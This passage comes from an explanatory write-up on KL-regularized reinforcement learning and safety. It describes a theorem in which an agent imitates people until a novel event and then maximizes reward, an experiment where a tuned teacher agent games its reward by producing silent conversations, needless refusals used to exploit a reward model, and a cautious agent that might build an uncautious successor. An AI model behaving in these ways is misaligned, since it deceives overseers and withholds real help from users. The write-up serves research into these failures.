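3. Before E, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
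4. Once E happens, the variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, so the imitator gives the plan at least that share of its probability. An agent that follows the plan has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits.

For example, one program might predict that a clerk will do ordinary office work forever. A variant might predict ordinary work until the first day of 2030, then whatever maximizes reward. Both programs fit all records from before 2030 equally well.

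If Δ were 29 bits, the imitator would give the plan a probability of about one in 540 million, so sampling from it would practically never produce the plan. But an agent could follow the plan every time, using about 20 nats of its allowance in total. It could also imitate the people until a suitable event occurred and save its whole allowance for that moment.

More training data barely helps, because the formula doesn't include the amount of data. K(E) does grow with experience, since fewer simple events remain that have never happened. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

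The theorem shows that the KL divergence needed for bad behavior is fixed and doesn't depend on how the trusted people behave. It doesn't show whether today's KL limits are loose enough to allow that much divergence. Code for a search and Bayes' rule would probably take far more than 29 bits, and Cohen and colleagues don't estimate Δ for a real system.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To look for the same effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model for the teacher. After each reply from the student, another model scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

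A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the agent ignored it after finding a good strategy, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a network that enforced a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its agent learned to collect much less reward than the others.

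The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and empty exchanges are short, so more of them fit into a conversation. If an empty exchange takes 10 tokens and a friendly one takes 50, then in 250 tokens the agent can earn 12.5 from 25 empty exchanges but at most 5 from five friendly ones.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish the silence, and continuing the silence then used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. Ten nats was too small a budget to change the spacing or ensure that the student's replies were empty, but the agent still used nearly all of it to move the conversation toward silence.

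GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The margins of error, between 2 and 5 percentage points, are consistent with about 300 comparisons in each row. They don't measure variation between training runs, and there were only three usable runs for each budget. An automated judge from 2023 is also a weak measure of teaching quality, although telling a conversation from a series of blanks isn't hard.

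The penalty for silence became small partly because each empty turn makes another more likely, as in the loops described earlier. The student's lines were sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which is almost greedy decoding and probably helped the silence persist.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents were further from real teachers than from the base model. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in one of every 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written, "I didn't want to bother you." This is plausible, but they didn't measure it, and web text may contain blank worksheets and empty script templates that look like silent conversations. If so, the model correctly learned the silence from text that didn't record good teaching.

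A follow-up could remove this doubt by using a known language model in place of the trusted people. Researchers would train an imitator on that model's conversations, then tune an agent while limiting its KL divergence from the imitator. They could then compute the agent's divergence from the original model directly.

### Why the total matters

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the allowance per token, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats for the 20-nat agent. Despite the smaller allowance, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Switching to silence uses part of the budget only once, and a longer conversation gives the agent more time to benefit from the switch.

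The average per token can therefore be small even when the agent's behavior has changed completely. A switch that adds 10 nats to the total averages only 0.001 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. Even an allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10,000 nats over a million tokens. Under the theorem, that would allow about 1.8 kilobytes of extra program, which might be enough for quite an elaborate plan.

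In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) complain instead that KL penalties are too strict, because penalizing changes to token probabilities restricts training more than necessary. Both complaints can be right, because the KL divergence measures how improbable a change is, not how much it matters. If the reference model writes "children" and "kids" equally often and the tuned model always writes "kids", each use adds 0.69 nats to the divergence. Thirty uses add about 21 nats, which is more than the teacher's entire KL budget for switching to silence.

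A commenter on the forum post about the burning building thinks a KL penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating on its task. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, another commenter suggests checking whether behavior looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text, but acknowledges that someone would have to test this idea. The silent teacher would probably fail such a check, since "the teacher never spoke" is an odd summary of a lesson.

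### From silence to needless refusals

Silence earned a reliable, middling reward whatever the student had said. A stock refusal could earn a chat model the same kind of reward. Miao and colleagues list overly cautious answers and excessive redundancy among the ways tuned models exploit a flawed reward model.

Suppose a model can't predict which of its answers to a difficult but harmless question the reward model will score highly, so each has an expected reward of 0.4. A polite refusal always gets 0.5, and the reference model refuses 1% of the time. The tuned model that best satisfies the tuning objective refuses 2.7% of the time when the weight on the KL penalty, β, is 0.1, and 99.6% of the time when β is 0.01. Always refusing gives a KL divergence from the reference model of log 100, or 4.6 nats, whether a helpful answer would have taken 50 tokens or 5,000.

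These refusals also appear in ordinary sampling, unlike those that appear only in a search for the most likely output. This is because tuning has changed the model's probabilities, so changing the decoder won't fix the problem.

A chat model's refusals are only partly comparable to the teacher's silence. Silence was nearly always a bad way to teach, but a refusal is a fault only when the request was harmless, and developers deliberately reward refusals of dangerous requests. A chat model may also refuse too often because human raters preferred caution or the example answers it was trained on were cautious. Cohen and colleagues tested only silence, so their experiment doesn't measure how many needless refusals come from optimization.

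Miao and colleagues propose penalizing unusual answers instead of unusual tokens. Their reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers meant to keep only what matters to human preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the answers that exploited the reward were far from those of the model before reinforcement learning, while normal answers stayed close. The penalty grows with this distance. It might catch a model that suddenly refuses everything, but because the distance is measured from an earlier model's answers, it can't detect faults that model already had.

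### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the ordinary Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. The ordinary imitator averages over its hypotheses, so an action keeps some probability if any of them predicts it. The pessimistic imitator considers only the more plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

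It ranks the hypotheses by weight and counts one as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Suppose α = 0.2 and three hypotheses, whose weights sum to 1, describe how a trusted driver reacts to an unfamiliar obstacle. The first two pass. The third has a weight of 0.1, below the required 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so it is excluded.

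| | Brake | Swerve | Accelerate | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A, weight 0.6 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis B, weight 0.3 | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Hypothesis C, weight 0.1 | 20% | 20% | 60% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 59% | 29% | 12% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

If hypothesis A is true, the driver never accelerates. The ordinary imitator still assigns a 12% probability to accelerating, which an optimizer could raise. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero probability, so no agent with a finite KL budget can accelerate.

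The pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the people it imitates do, as long as the true hypothesis is among those it keeps. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people. Unlike with an ordinary imitator, limiting the first therefore also limits the second.

If hypothesis C were true, leaving it out would break the guarantee. Lowering α to 0.05 would keep it in, but the imitator would then ask for help 60% of the time. For the imitator to keep the true hypothesis at every step with at least 99% probability, α must be less than 1% of that hypothesis's starting weight, which could be tiny.

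Requests for help become rarer over time. An earlier theorem by Cohen and others shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, even over infinitely many steps. That still allows many requests. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

Nobody knows how to compute or faithfully approximate this imitator for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments on the remedy. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step toward it, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss the hypothesis that matters. They also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, and that their base model and training were too weak to show the full failure the theorem describes.

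### How much people's behavior can guide a more capable agent

Keeping an agent close to human behavior also limits what it can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best possible. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. People can recognize a cured disease or a won chess game even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it, so the commenter thinks rewards carry over to new situations better than examples of behavior do. Another commenter replies that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behavior probably is too.

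Later work keeps the idea of asking for help but drops the requirement to imitate. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that tries to maximize the chance of never making an irreparable error. Small risks matter because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding such an error for 1,000 steps. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and it assumes that an action the mentor called safe is probably safe in similar situations. The aim is for the agent's shortfall relative to the mentor to approach zero.

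*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a common method in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the best. No answer can become more than N times as likely this way, but when N is large, the chosen answers can still differ greatly from typical ones and exploit errors in the reward model. The paper applies pessimism directly to the reward estimates instead of forcing the choice to stay close to the original model.

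Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make the agent itself afraid of the unfamiliar. The true rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. If it sees a probability p of receiving −L from now on, its expected reward is at most

1 − (L + 1) × p

A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of a bad outcome is enough to trigger this. Long experience of good rewards makes the agent confident in familiar situations, but after a simple event that has never happened before, it can't rule out that everything has changed, so the mentor takes over. In the theorem about imitators, the optimizer exploited such events.

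Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the complexity of event E in bits and C is a constant, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. Each additional bit of complexity therefore doubles the required L. Their limit on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to L, so protecting against events that take ten more bits to describe multiplies both the required L and this limit by 1,024.

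The agent can't be computed exactly either, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. The agent also avoids new things that would be good, and its safety depends on its mentors never causing the bad event themselves. It might build a second agent that lacks its caution, and a mentor who takes control of the first agent might be unable to stop the second.
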